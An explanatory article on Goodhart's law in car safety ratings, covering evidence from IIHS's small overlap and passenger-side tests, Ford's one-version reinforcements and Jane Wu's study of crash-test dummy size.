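# Do carmakers design for the test? Goodhart's law in IIHS and Euro NCAP ratings of driver assistance

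## What do car safety ratings measure, and how can a test become a target?

Car safety ratings are published scores that let buyers compare how new cars perform in crash tests and, since the early 2010s, in tests of systems that brake or steer to prevent a crash. The best-known scores come from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in the United States and the European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP). Neither organisation can keep a car off the market, but governments can by setting minimum standards. In Europe a new model must pass legally required tests to get type approval, the official permission to sell it. In the United States carmakers themselves certify that their cars meet federal standards.

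Consumer safety ratings assess cars beyond the legal minimum. In the US, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) runs a rating scheme alongside its mandatory standards, and a car that meets those standards can still earn only one star. NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) Notice* (2025) describes the scheme as "a consumer information program, not a compliance program".

Safety ratings influence carmakers only because high scores attract buyers. A car can score well because it is safer or merely because it suits the test.

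### Who runs the ratings, and who pays

Three insurance associations founded IIHS in 1959, according to IIHS's *Who we are*, and insurers still fund it. More than 100 companies contribute, and IIHS's *Membership* puts their share of US private car liability premiums at 94%. Insurers pay when their customers crash, so they gain from fewer and milder crashes and have little stake in which brand sells. IIHS began rating cars in 1995. It grades cars as good, acceptable, marginal or poor on each test, and gives the best all-round performers a Top Safety Pick or Top Safety Pick+ award. IIHS buys its test cars from dealers, according to its *About our tests*, but a carmaker that requests a test reimburses it for the car. Under the policy in *Verified Manufacturer Tests* (2024), IIHS bases some grades on crash tests that carmakers run themselves and submit for it to check.

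Euro NCAP, a non-profit association, has tested cars since 1997, and about 90% of new cars sold carry a valid rating. Its members include several national transport ministries. Carmakers cannot join, but they can sponsor tests. According to Euro NCAP's *Car safety testing*, each member sponsors at least one test a year, and manufacturers often request ratings for their own models. Euro NCAP says it follows the same procedure whoever pays, and that its staff can buy cars anonymously or pick them at random from production. Carmakers have the test protocols in advance, so they can prepare however independent the testers are.

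The Australasian New Car Assessment Program (ANCAP) does the same job for Australia and New Zealand. The Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads' *Australasian New Car Assessment Program* lists both countries' governments and motoring clubs, an insurer and a road safety foundation among ANCAP's backers. ANCAP also uses Euro NCAP's results because Euro NCAP tests more cars than ANCAP can (GoAuto, 2023). Carmakers supply some of the cars for local tests, and Gover's *European crash testing pays off for ANCAP* counted 33 of these, together worth about two million Australian dollars.

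The US government's New Car Assessment Program is the oldest of the four. NHTSA set it up in 1978 and began frontal crash tests a year later. It awards stars for frontal, side and rollover performance, and separate checkmarks for driver assistance. The stars appear on the window sticker, but buyers can find the checkmarks only on the agency's website. For the checkmarks, NHTSA relies on carmakers' attestations that their systems pass. NHTSA updates its program more slowly than Euro NCAP, which revises its requirements every three years. The last major US upgrade took effect with model year 2011, and in 2025 NHTSA put off its first pedestrian protection tests to model year 2027 after the industry asked for more time. Regular updates matter because a test stops being useful once every car passes it. IIHS dropped its roof strength test in 2022 partly for that reason.

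### Crash protection and crash avoidance

Crash protection covers how a car protects people in a collision, including its cabin strength, its belts and airbags, and how soft the bonnet is if a pedestrian's head hits it. Crash avoidance covers anything that prevents the collision or reduces its speed beforehand. IIHS president David Harkey argued for avoidance in IIHS (2026), saying that "the safest crash is the one that never happens."

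Much of crash avoidance depends on driver assistance systems, which warn, brake or steer while a human remains responsible for driving. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies the brakes when it predicts a collision. Lane support warns the driver, or steers the car back, when the car drifts out of its lane. Partial automation controls both speed and steering, but the driver must keep watching the road.

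A crash test destroys the car, so a laboratory runs only a few, each at one speed and one overlap (the share of the car's width that meets the barrier). The original IIHS frontal test, for instance, used a 40% overlap at 64 km/h. An automatic emergency braking (AEB) test usually leaves the car undamaged, so testers can repeat it at a range of speeds, but always within a scenario, a scripted conflict such as a child running out from behind parked cars. Both kinds of test use a small number of staged events to represent all the crashes that people have.

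The overall result combines these parts by a public formula. From 2009 to 2025 Euro NCAP scored adult occupants, child occupants, vulnerable road users and safety assistance; since 2026 it has scored safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and post-crash safety. The IIHS awards work as a checklist, which an engineering department can work through line by line. To win a Top Safety Pick+ in 2026, a car needs a good grade for avoiding pedestrians and at least an acceptable one for avoiding other vehicles, with the system standard on every version. It must also meet conditions on crash tests and headlights (AutoConnectedCar, *IIHS New Top Safety Pick + & Top Safety Pick Awards Requirements*, 2026).

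### What a good score is worth

IIHS has asked dealers how good crash test ratings affect sales. Volvo dealers reported selling 41% more S60 saloons in the week after IIHS published the car's good grade in a new crash test than in the week before (IIHS, *Subaru, Volvo dealers report sales boost from good crash test ratings*, 2013). Subaru dealers reported a 14% rise for the Forester, while sales at Jeep, whose models had done badly, stayed roughly flat. This evidence is weak because the dealers reported their own sales, the comparison covers only two weeks, and IIHS had an interest in the answers.

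Carmakers and consumer advisers nonetheless act as if the ratings matter. Carmakers often cite IIHS awards in their marketing, according to *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?* (Duong and Scott, 2025). In Britain, the consumer magazine Which? automatically labels any car with three or fewer Euro NCAP stars a "Don't Buy", according to its article *Revealed*.

Michiel van Ratingen, Euro NCAP's secretary general, told journalists in Brussels in 2026 that where people get paid to deliver five stars, "you optimise your vehicle to become five stars ...". He called this the downside of Euro NCAP, according to Smy's *Euro NCAP to stop automakers 'gaming' crash tests with real-world testing*, and described the temptation to collect the points for one test condition and ignore everything around it. He was presenting new rules meant to fix the problem, so he had reason to state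 it strongly. At the same event he also defended the incentive, which tempts firms to tune for the test but also gets safety equipment into cars. He said in Smy's *Safety tech not making new cars too expensive, says Euro NCAP* that it would be naive to think a marketing department puts a feature on a car just because it adds safety.

Some brands choose not to add the equipment needed for a high rating. When the Dacia Duster and Suzuki Swift earned three stars each, Euro NCAP said that for these brands "the emphasis is on affordability". Both cars had the emergency braking and lane-keeping that European law now requires, and did little more. Dacia does not dispute the choice. After its seven-seat Jogger received one star, its vice-president Lionel Jaillet said that customers "are not willing to pay" for the electronic aids that would have raised the score, as Auto Express' *One-star Euro NCAP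 rating for new Dacia Jogger doesn't faze manufacturer* reported. Euro NCAP's technical director, Richard Schram, gave a more favourable view in 2026, saying that Dacia aims for three stars and ends up significantly better than regulation. His comment fits poorly with Euro NCAP's earlier assessment of the Duster's driver assistance.

Euro NCAP also lets a maker earn a second rating for a car with an optional safety pack, provided the maker expects at least a quarter of buyers to have it. The CUPRA Raval, rated in 2026, has four stars as standard and five with the pack. Its crash protection score is 91% in both versions, so the fifth star comes entirely from the pack's electronics, which raise the crash avoidance score from 66% to 77% and the safe driving score from 58% to 72%.

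### Goodhart's law

What van Ratingen described is an example of Goodhart's law, which comes from monetary policy. In the 1970s central banks chose certain measures of the money supply as targets because those measures had tracked the wider economy. The relationships then broke down, most severely for the measures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". In *Goodhart's Law* (2018) he recalls this as a "humorous, throwaway line". In 1997 the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the broader version that people quote today: when a measure becomes a target, it tends to stop being a good measure of what it stood for.

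*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four distinct mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. It uses G for the goal and M for the metric, and describes a regulator who cannot observe G and so accepts anything whose M is at least a threshold c. For cars, G is how well a model protects people on the road, M is its score, and c is the minimum score for five stars.

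Regressional Goodhart can occur without any misbehaviour. The metric is the goal plus noise, M = G + noise, so picking the highest scores also tends to pick lucky ones. In a crash test of a single car, sources of noise include the exact position of the dummy and small variations between cars of the same model. Suppose that true protection varies between models with a standard deviation of 10 points, and that the noise averages zero with a standard deviation of 5, both following a bell curve. On average, 100/(100 + 25), or 80%, of a car's lead is then real, so a model that scores 20 points above average is typically only 16 points better. A less noisy test shrinks this effect, but no choice of test removes it.

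Extremal Goodhart occurs when pursuing a high score leads carmakers to designs so extreme that the earlier relationship between score and safety no longer holds. Among cars with ordinary AEB, a more sensitive system may well prevent more collisions. If carmakers raise sensitivity much further to gain points, the car brakes for pedestrians who were not going to step off the kerb, and its owner switches the system off.

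In causal Goodhart, the rating body's intervention breaks the link between a feature and safety. For example, cars with lane support might crash less mainly because the firms that fitted it first also had the best safety engineers. If a rating body notices this pattern and gives points for lane support, every firm will fit it, but the other firms won't gain those engineers, so the feature will no longer indicate a safer car.

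Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with its own aims. A carmaker wants stars at the lowest cost, so it might strengthen the front of the car only on the side the test hits. IIHS began testing the passenger side in 2017 to make sure improvements reached both sides. Manheim and Garrabrant use the term "cobra effect" for cases where the regulator created the motive by offering a reward. The term comes from a story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

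El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law weak when pushing the metric further does nothing for the goal, and strong when it harms the goal. They prove that which of these happens depends on how often very large gaps between metric and goal occur. A reinforcement that earns points without making the car safer would be a weak case, while an oversensitive brake that causes rear-end collisions would be a strong one.

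### Four cases to keep apart

Complaints that carmakers "design for the test" run together several things that deserve different responses.

Designing for a test may lead to a real improvement, in which case the public should want carmakers to do it. In *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program*, Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026) estimate that better performance in IIHS crash tests saved 48,352 lives from 1999 to 2024, compared with what would have happened if the share of good-rated cars had never risen. All three work for IIHS and they made few adjustments for who drives which car, so the figure is rough.

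A coverage gap is a kind of crash or road user that the test leaves out, whether or not anyone exploits the omission. For more than four decades, a car could earn top marks from the U.S. government without any test of the harm it would do to a pedestrian. A gap can also be deliberate. Frontal crash tests simulate a collision between two cars of equal weight, so they don't measure what a heavy car does to a lighter one. Duong and Scott cite estimates that an extra 1,000 pounds raises the risk of death in the other vehicle by up to 47%. They still see a benefit in keeping weight out of the ratings, because they estimate that crediting it would lead buyers to choose cars about 7 pounds heavier for every 100 pounds that the average car on the road gains.

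Test-specific optimisation is a design change that raises the score in the tested condition but does little or nothing in similar untested ones. In Auto Express's *Euro NCAP car crash safety ratings get major four-pronged shake-up*, a Euro NCAP official said that some manufacturers had tuned their driver assistance to the organisation's tests at the expense of real situations, while others had not. Such tuning breaks no rule, and it may result simply from engineers working with a fixed budget and a published list of test conditions, without any decision to game the tests.

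A carmaker commits fraud when it breaks a rule by deceiving the tester, for example with a specially prepared car, doctored data, or software that recognises the test and behaves differently during it.

Scores alone cannot distinguish these cases. When NHTSA added forward collision warning to its programme in 2011, about 6% of vehicles had a system that met the criteria; by 2023 the share was 92%. The share with automatic braking for imminent crashes rose from under 5% in 2017 to over 80% for model year 2023. NHTSA takes these figures as proof that its checkmarks encourage better cars. They show that carmakers responded, and some of the gain is probably real, because a car without automatic braking cannot brake by itself. But the figures would be the same if many of those systems worked well only under test conditions.

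The most direct way to check whether a car was designed for the test is to change the test slightly and run it again, at another speed or on the other side of the car. A real improvement should carry over, while test-specific optimisation leads to a sharp drop in performance just outside the tested condition. The new test must be about as hard as the original, or the added difficulty alone may explain the drop. Checking whether rival models drop as far helps too. Taking the car apart can also settle the question if it reveals a brace only where the barrier strikes.

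Crash records reveal gaps in what a test covers. IIHS introduced its small overlap test in 2012 after studying how people were still dying in cars with good frontal ratings. If a weakness that a test misses is just as common in models designed before that test existed, carmakers did not create it by tuning for the test. Crash records are also the only direct evidence that a rating saves lives, but they take years to build up, and careful drivers may prefer highly rated cars, which could make the ratings look more predictive than they are. To check for fraud, testers can buy a car anonymously and repeat the original test. If the maker optimised the model for the test, the purchased car will earn the same score, but if the maker specially prepared the original test car, the purchased one will not match it.

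## What happened when crash tests moved to an untested part of the car?

By 2012 nearly every new car did well in the frontal crash tests run by IIHS and the US government, yet frontal crashes still killed more than 10,000 people a year in the United States. IIHS responded by adding a crash test that hit a part of the car no American or European rating had covered. Five years later it began grading the other side of the car in the same test, with the same speed, barrier and overlap.

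### The small overlap test

In the small overlap test, a car hits a rigid, five-foot-tall barrier at 40 mph (64 km/h), overlapping it by only a quarter of the car's width, on the driver's side. A belted dummy the size of an average man sits at the wheel. IIHS's *Small Overlap Frontal Crashworthiness Evaluation Crash Test Protocol* (2012) allows the speed to vary by only 1 km/h and the overlap by only one percentage point. The crash resembles a front corner hitting another car, a tree or a pole.

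Most cars of the time had their main crush structures, the parts that crumple to absorb energy, in the middle half of the front end. A barrier that covers 40% of the car's width hits some of these structures, but one that covers 25% can miss them, leaving the cabin to withstand the impact with little help. As Automotive Fleet's *Acura TL, Volvo S60 Draw Top Ratings* explains, the force then goes into the front wheel, the suspension and the firewall (the panel between engine and cabin), and often drives the wheel back into the footwell.

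In IIHS's 2009 study of vehicles with good frontal ratings, small overlap crashes made up nearly a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured people in the front seats. To choose a barrier for the small overlap test, Sherwood, Mueller and colleagues ran 16 full-scale crashes with three midsize models (*Development of a frontal small overlap crashworthiness evaluation test*, 2013).

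IIHS first tested 11 luxury and near-luxury cars, which tend to get new safety features first. Only the Acura TL and the Volvo S60 earned a good rating. Small SUVs did no better the following year, when 11 of 13 were rated marginal or poor. The newly redesigned Toyota RAV4 was among those rated poor, according to Geiger, in *IIHS*. It still kept its Top Safety Pick award, which was based on the older tests.

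These low grades show that the older tests missed a weakness, but not that anyone had tuned a car to those tests. A small overlap crash is much harder on the cabin than a moderate one, so a car designed in good faith around the middle of its front end could fail it. But carmakers could have known about the danger, because Volvo had run similar crashes in its own laboratory since the late 1980s.

Carmakers responded quickly to the small overlap test. Mueller, Brethwaite and colleagues (2014), in *Structural design strategies for improved small overlap crashworthiness performance*, found that 13 carmakers had already redesigned models for it. All of them reinforced the cabin. Some also added parts that catch the barrier and push the car sideways, or structures in the front wings that absorb energy. In eight models that IIHS crashed before and after the changes, intrusion (how far the structure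 pushes into the cabin) fell by 6 to 45 cm.

The redesigns had side effects. A stiffer cabin slows down more abruptly, and a car that slides off the barrier throws the dummy outwards. In three cases the belts and airbags didn't compensate, and the risk of injury went up. Still, drivers gained overall. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) reports that drivers of good-rated vehicles were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of poor-rated ones.

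### The same crash on the passenger's side

While inspecting these redesigned cars, IIHS engineers noticed that some had extra structure only on the left, where the driver sits in an American car. They crashed seven small SUVs with good driver's-side grades on the right side, at the same speed and overlap. They had also removed the bumper covers to see whether the two sides looked alike. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) gives the grade that each SUV would have earned.

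| Model | Passenger's-side grade | Did the two sides look alike? | Passenger's side compared with driver's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Yes | Slightly weaker structure |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Acceptable | Yes | Almost identical structure, but a dummy's head slid between the airbags |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Acceptable | Yes | Slightly more intrusion |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Acceptable | Yes | Substantially more intrusion |
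| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Marginal | No | About 25 cm more intrusion; the door hinge pillar tore off |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Marginal | Yes | Substantially more intrusion |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Poor | No | About 33 cm more intrusion; the door opened |

IIHS thought the differences between the two sides of the Tucson and the CR-V might be no larger than those between two crashes of the same car. Cars are also never quite symmetrical, since the mountings for the steering wheel and pedals can brace the floor on the driver's side. But four of the seven cars had a clear structural weakness on the right. *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses* (Mueller and Nolan, 2016), the paper behind the study, attributes the different grades for the two sides mainly to intrusion.

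Any one-sided design in the Forester and the CX-5 would be harder to see. Carmakers can strengthen a cabin with a different steel or a few extra millimetres of thickness, and neither shows from outside. IIHS thought Subaru and Mazda had probably done this on the driver's side only, which it inferred from the crash results and from how other firms had redesigned their cars.

IIHS states that Toyota reinforced the driver's side of the RAV4 in later model years but not the passenger's side. The reinforcement seems to account for most of the difference between the two sides in IIHS's crash tests. When IIHS crashed an unreinforced 2013 RAV4 on the driver's side, the pillar that carries the front door moved inwards by up to 31 cm. On the unreinforced passenger's side of the 2015 model, it moved 40 cm. The two sides therefore differed by about 9 cm before the reinforcement and roughly 33 cm afterwards.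 Each measurement comes from a single crash, so the reinforcement's share of the gap is approximate.

As a control, IIHS then crashed the RAV4 and the CR-V on the passenger's side again, this time with the older, moderate overlap of 40%. Both did about as well as on the driver's side and would have earned good grades. Becky Mueller, the IIHS engineer who led the study, wasn't surprised. Carmakers sell many of these models worldwide, and in countries that drive on the left, testers run the moderate overlap crash on the right side of the car, where the driver sits. Only IIHS ran the small overlap crash, and it tested only the left side.

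The RAV4 protected its passenger well in the kind of crash that somebody tested on the right side but badly in the kind that nobody tested there, so the control rules out a right side that was simply weak. This is one of the clearest examples of test-specific optimisation in the crash test record, although the control covered only two cars.

### Were carmakers fixing the more urgent side first?

Carmakers could also have improved the driver's side first for reasons unrelated to the test. Every car on the road has a driver, but many have no front passenger. Front-seat passengers accounted for about 17% of vehicle occupant deaths in 2013. A firm with limited time and money would save more lives by starting on the driver's side, whether or not IIHS tested there.

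IIHS itself had encouraged carmakers to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more vehicles quickly, said David Zuby, its chief research officer. In Mays, *Driver, Passenger May Not Get Same Crash Protection*, IIHS spokesman Russ Rader called the one-sided repairs a "Band-Aid approach" for models designed before the test. He expected both sides to match once a carmaker designed a new model from scratch.

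Mays also asked every major carmaker whether it had made one-sided fixes. Honda said its structures gave the same protection on both sides, which the CR-V's result roughly supports. Fiat Chrysler said it designed for real-world safety, not outside tests. Toyota declined to answer because the information was proprietary, and GM, Nissan and Ford didn't respond.

A carmaker that cared only about saving lives and one that cared only about ratings would both have started with the driver's side. The one that cared about lives would then have moved on to the passenger's side as soon as it reasonably could, while the other would have waited for a test of that side.

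By that measure, the innocent explanation holds up only moderately well. The RAV4's poor passenger's-side rating applies to every model year from 2013 to 2018, so Toyota kept its temporary repair until it replaced the design. The Forester's marginal rating also ran through 2018. Reworking the body of a car already in production can be expensive, which may excuse the delay, but that doesn't excuse new designs. According to Luu's *How do cars do in out-of-sample crash testing?*, Volkswagen introduced two models in 2015, well after the driver's-side test began, that earned good grades on the driver's side but only acceptable ones on the passenger's side. An acceptable grade is a modest shortfall, however, and the newest car in the 2016 study, the Tucson, did well on both sides.

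IIHS began publishing passenger's-side grades in October 2017 and required a good or acceptable one for its 2018 Top Safety Pick+ award. It first graded 13 midsize cars, all with good driver's-side grades. IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017) reported that ten also earned a good grade on the passenger's side. The Volkswagen Jetta was rated acceptable, and the Chevrolet Malibu and Volkswagen Passat were rated marginal because the passenger dummy's head slid off the airbag and hit the dashboard, according to The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers*.

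No car in that group had a poor or marginal structure, a much better result than that of the small SUVs 16 months before. Mueller thought some firms had been "paying attention" to the 2016 study, and many of the cars had new passenger airbags that seemed designed for the coming test. The study probably had less effect on their structures, since 16 months is a short time to redesign a car body. Several carmakers may already have been building both sides to a similar standard. In some models, though, the two sides still differed. The Mazda 6, which earned a good grade overall, had about 23 cm of intrusion at the door pillar on the passenger's side and 13 cm on the driver's.

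Later grades varied by vehicle type. Five of the next seven small SUVs earned a good grade in 2018, according to Safe Home Alabama's *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crash Test*. Among midsize SUVs, the Ford Explorer and Jeep Grand Cherokee were rated poor. Rader told Michigan Public (2018) that both companies had launched the vehicles before the test existed. The Explorer's grade probably had nothing to do with tuning, because its structure had also performed poorly on the driver's side, as InsuranceNewsNet's *Passenger-Side Tests of Midsize SUVs Reveal Some Major Flaws* notes.

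Pickups' results looked much more like those of the small SUVs in 2016. By March 2019 IIHS had graded 11 pickups on the passenger's side, rating three good, two acceptable, five marginal and one poor, according to Automotive World's *Most pickups need better passenger-side protection*. All but the Nissan Frontier and Toyota Tundra had earned good grades on the driver's side, AutoTrader.ca's *IIHS Rates Pickup Trucks in Passenger Side Small Overlap Crashes* (2019) reported. Six of the nine trucks with a good grade on the driver's side therefore scored at least one grade lower on the passenger's side, seven years after IIHS introduced the small overlap test. Jeep Wranglers from 2022 onwards have a large, visible bracket on the passenger's side of the frame, just behind the front wheel, that The Autopian's *A New Crash Test Is Kicking Automakers' Butts* identifies as a patch for the small overlap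 crash.

Starting with the driver was reasonable, and IIHS had asked for it. But the urgency of protecting drivers doesn't easily explain why so many firms stopped there until a grade depended on the passenger side. Rader had mentioned that IIHS avoided this problem in its roof strength test by picking the left or right side at random, so carmakers had to reinforce both.

### One pickup, two levels of protection

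A carmaker could also reinforce one version of a model and not another, as Ford did with its F-150 pickup in 2015. IIHS (2015) crashed two versions on the driver's side. The crew cab, which has four full doors, was rated good. The extended cab, which has two small rear doors, was rated marginal overall and poor for structure. The crash pushed its floor and pedals 25 to 33 cm towards the dummy and jammed the dummy's legs against the dashboard.

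The crew cab had "wheel blockers", bars welded to the frame in front of and behind the front wheels. In a crash they deflect the wheel outwards, away from the cabin. The extended cab had none. IIHS normally tests only the best-selling body style and had planned to test only the crew cab. It added the extended cab after the trade paper Automotive News pointed out that it lacked the bars, according to Gardner Business Media's *Ford F-150 Super Cab Scores Poorly in IIHS Safety Test*.

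Zuby said Ford had added the parts to win a good rating and an award, and that this "shortchanges buyers" who assumed the extended cab was just as safe. Buyers had little reason to doubt that it was, since the government's programme gave both versions five stars for frontal protection.

Ford told Autoblog (2015) that it had changed the crew cab first because it made up 83% of the F-150's retail sales, and that the other cabs would get the changes for 2016. It also said that the two versions offered similar protection, which is hard to reconcile with the crash results. IIHS's *2018 Ford F-150* confirms that extended cabs have had wheel blockers since the 2016 model year, as Ford promised, and gives these cabs a good grade. Ford also reinforced the door pillars and sills, according to Consumer Reports' *Ford F-150 Tops Latest Pickup Truck Crash Tests*.

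Ford's choice of which truck to start with fits both its own explanation and the suspicion that it was chasing the award. IIHS tests the best-selling version, so a firm that started with its most popular truck would also start with the one IIHS was going to crash. The quick repair counts in Ford's favour, but Ford first told IIHS only that it was "evaluating possible changes", so it may not have settled on the 2016 changes before the poor result.

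### A heavier side crash

In 2021 IIHS made the barrier in its side test hit harder, rather than moving the point of impact as the passenger's-side test had. In the original side test, from 2003, a 3,300-pound barrier hit the car at 31 mph. The new barrier weighs 4,200 pounds, about as much as a midsize SUV, and travels at 37 mph. Because kinetic energy rises with mass and with the square of speed, it carries about 82% more energy. Its new front surface also behaves more like a real SUV or pickup, and bends around the pillar between the front and rear doors.

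IIHS's *Small SUVs struggle in new, tougher side test* (2021) reported results for the first 20 small SUVs tested. All 20 had earned a good rating in the original side test, but only the Mazda CX-5 earned one in the new test. Nine were rated acceptable, eight marginal and two poor. The Honda HR-V's pillar began to tear away from the frame, and the side of the car caved in almost to the centre of the driver's seat.

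These results don't show that carmakers gamed the old test in all 19 cases. The new crash was far more violent than the old one, and IIHS had expected such results. The vehicles also fell short for many different reasons, including weak pillars, poor airbag coverage and high forces on the chest or pelvis. The failures might have looked more alike if carmakers had all tailored their designs to the old test in the same way.

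The new test exposed differences between cars that the old grade had hidden. All 20 models had good structures at the lower energy, but only eight did at the higher one. By 2021 almost all models earned a good grade in the original test, up from about one in five when it began. The grade showed that a car had passed the threshold but not by how much, and carmakers had nothing to gain in the ratings from going further.

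Later groups scored better. Ten of 18 midsize SUVs earned a good grade, according to IIHS's *Most midsize SUVs perform well in new side test* (2022), as did three of the four large pickups in IIHS's *Large pickups offer strong side protection but falter in back seat safety*. But these were different vehicles, not improved versions of the first 20, which weakens the evidence of recovery. They also ride higher, so the barrier hits them lower down, which IIHS thinks may help. IIHS made the new test a condition of its awards in 2023, giving carmakers the same incentive that had led them to improve on the original test.

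### Which carmakers did well before they had to?

A new test can also show which carmakers were already protecting people in crashes that the ratings didn't yet cover. The software engineer Dan Luu used the small overlap tests to compare 12 makes, although the detailed results cover 14. Luu counted only models released before or around the time IIHS introduced each test, because carmakers could have designed later models to pass it.

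Volvo stood out because every model Luu examined earned a good grade in the roof strength test and in both small overlap tests when IIHS introduced them. Volvo modified only the XC60, changing when its side curtain airbag went off. Volvo probably did well because it had been running its own small overlap crash tests for more than two decades. It says it also tests rollovers and cars running off the road into a ditch, which the rating bodies don't test.

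Mercedes and BMW did less well at first. The one unmodified Mercedes with a driver's-side grade was rated marginal, as were both BMWs. But in the later passenger's-side test, all five BMWs and most of the Mercedes models were rated good, so these firms, unlike some others, had apparently taken the driver's-side test as a warning about both sides. Of six unmodified Toyotas, one was rated acceptable on the driver's side, four marginal and one poor, and Toyota seems to have made its later changes mostly on that side. Chevrolet raised one model from marginal to good on the driver's side, but the model was then rated marginal on the passenger's side.

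Luu concludes that almost all carmakers were optimising for the benchmark rather than for overall safety. The passenger's-side grades support this conclusion for several makes, but the 2012 driver's-side grades support only the milder claim that most firms neglected a known kind of crash that nobody graded.

The comparison of individual makes rests on little data, with only one relevant Tesla and two BMWs on the driver's side. IIHS often publishes a grade only for the modified version of a model, which hides how the original would have done. It also usually crashes just one car of each model, and a second can behave differently. When a camera fault made IIHS repeat its test of the Dodge Dart, the driver's door opened in the second crash after staying shut in the first.

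Nor does Volvo's record carry over to every new test. Its XC40 was only acceptable in the 2021 side crash, with a marginal structure.

Luu also checked whether Volvo's advantage showed up in death rates and found no consistent sign of it. In three successive IIHS reports, Volvo models ranked among the best in their class, then in the middle, then among the worst. The Volkswagen Golf went from one of the highest death rates of any 2014 model to one of the lowest for 2017. These swings suggest that chance, and differences in who drives each car and where, can outweigh the effect of a car's design. The reports count only driver deaths, so they could not have revealed a weak passenger's side in any make.

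## Were people unlike the test dummy protected as well?

Some carmakers reinforced only the side of the car where IIHS had placed its dummy. A dummy also has a fixed size, so a car could protect people built like the dummy better than everyone else. Jane Wu, who studies business strategy at UCLA, looked for this pattern in *Measurement for Dummies* (2025). She used real crashes to examine what happened after the US government began testing cars for side impacts with a single dummy, the size of an average man.

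### A test with one body size

From September 1994, new models had to undergo a simulated side collision with one side impact dummy in the driver's seat and another in the seat behind. Wu (2022) explains in her doctoral thesis, *Essays on the Role of Metrics in Innovation*, that the government saved money by building this dummy from parts of an older one for frontal crashes. It therefore had the build of the median American man of the 1960s, who was 5 feet 8 inches tall and weighed 169 pounds. By 1994, women held almost half of US driving licences, and the average man was about 13 pounds heavier.

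The test was a legal requirement, not a consumer rating, but carmakers were probably responding partly to ratings. People in the industry told Wu that NHTSA had set the legal minimum low enough for essentially every car to pass. NHTSA had also announced plans to rate cars with the same dummy in a faster crash, so carmakers knew buyers would be able to compare their results. Those ratings began in 1996.

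Wu analysed more than 29,000 crashes from 1991 to 2007, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *In Car Safety, Why Some Companies Merely Meet a Standard*. Deaths in side crashes fell by 44% overall. The risk of dying fell by about 72% for people close to the dummy's height and weight, and by about 41% for people who were shorter, taller, lighter or heavier.

If 100 people of each kind would have died in the older cars, 28 of the dummy-sized people and 59 of the others would still have died in the newer ones. The rule saved many lives in both groups, and even the smaller reduction, 41%, is close to the 45–60% that Wu cites for seat belts. But about twice as much of the original risk remained for people unlike the dummy.

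### How Wu isolated the effect of the rule

Cars were becoming safer in the 1990s anyway, so a simple comparison of deaths before and after 1994 would have overstated the rule's effect. Wu instead compared deaths in side crashes between models that had been redesigned since the rule and models that had not, allowing for differences between models, production years and makes. This was possible because carmakers usually keep a model for four or five years before a major redesign, so when the rule arrived, some models were due for one soon and others were not.

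To see whether body size mattered, the thesis estimates an equation of this form:

risk of death = β₁ × redesigned + β₂ × dummy-sized + β₃ × (redesigned × dummy-sized) + controls

"Redesigned" and "dummy-sized" are each 1 if true and 0 if not. Wu defined dummy-sized as within about 5 cm of the dummy's height and 9 kg of its weight. β₁ is the change in risk for people unlike the dummy, which in the thesis is a fall of 1.6 percentage points. β₃ is the extra change for dummy-sized people, a further fall of 5.5 points.

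The thesis covers 22,715 vehicle occupants, fewer than the published paper, so its checks are only indirect evidence about the 2025 figures. Deaths in frontal and rear-end crashes did not change after the same redesigns, and neither did deaths in seats where the government had not put the dummy, as one would expect if carmakers were responding to the side test. But the estimates are imprecise. For frontal and rear-end crashes, the margin of error is about 2.4 points either way, so a fall as large as the 1.8 points Wu found for side crashes overall could have gone undetected. The same checks are more informative about body size, because they narrowly rule out a gap of 5.5 points between dummy-sized people and others.

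Wu also found no statistically significant decline in deaths before the redesigns, but she calculated that this test could easily have missed one. In the least favourable case she tried, it would have detected a steady decline only about a third of the time.

Some of the thesis's results are odd or fragile:

- Dummy-sized people gained about 7 points in total, although only 3.6% of everyone in the sample died. Their risk must have started at roughly twice the average or more, and it is hard to see why people of ordinary build would have been so vulnerable. If chance inflated the earlier figure, it also inflated the fall.
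- The extra gain was about 12 points for dummy-sized women and under 3 for dummy-sized men. Few women are that size, so a handful of deaths could have moved the estimate a long way.
- Among cars no more than five years old, the extra gain shrank to 3.5 points and was only marginally significant. This comparison uses half the data, which may be part of the reason.

The extra gain for dummy-sized people also appeared under several definitions of "dummy-sized" and in two other crash databases. One database lacked heights and weights, so Wu had to estimate them, and in the other the result was only marginally significant. Dummy-sized people probably gained more than others, but the gap could be much smaller than 72% against 41%.

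### Why some carmakers protected everyone

The published paper divides carmakers by how seriously they took safety and how skilled they were at measurement. Wu judged a firm's seriousness about safety by whether it had acted on reported safety problems before regulators ordered a recall. She judged its measurement skill by counting how often car-related patents cited scientific research on measurement and testing, using nearly 4,000 patents from before 1994.

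Firms with both traits cut deaths by about 54% across all body sizes. Firms with neither cut deaths by about 63% for dummy-sized people but produced no statistically significant gain for anyone else. These firms seem to have optimised for the test.

These firms may have neglected small or heavy people without anyone deciding to. In Wu's account, a carmaker that already understood side crashes treated the dummy as one example of the people it had to protect. A carmaker without that knowledge had little besides the dummy to guide its design, so it designed for the dummy. The thesis calls this "metric myopia".

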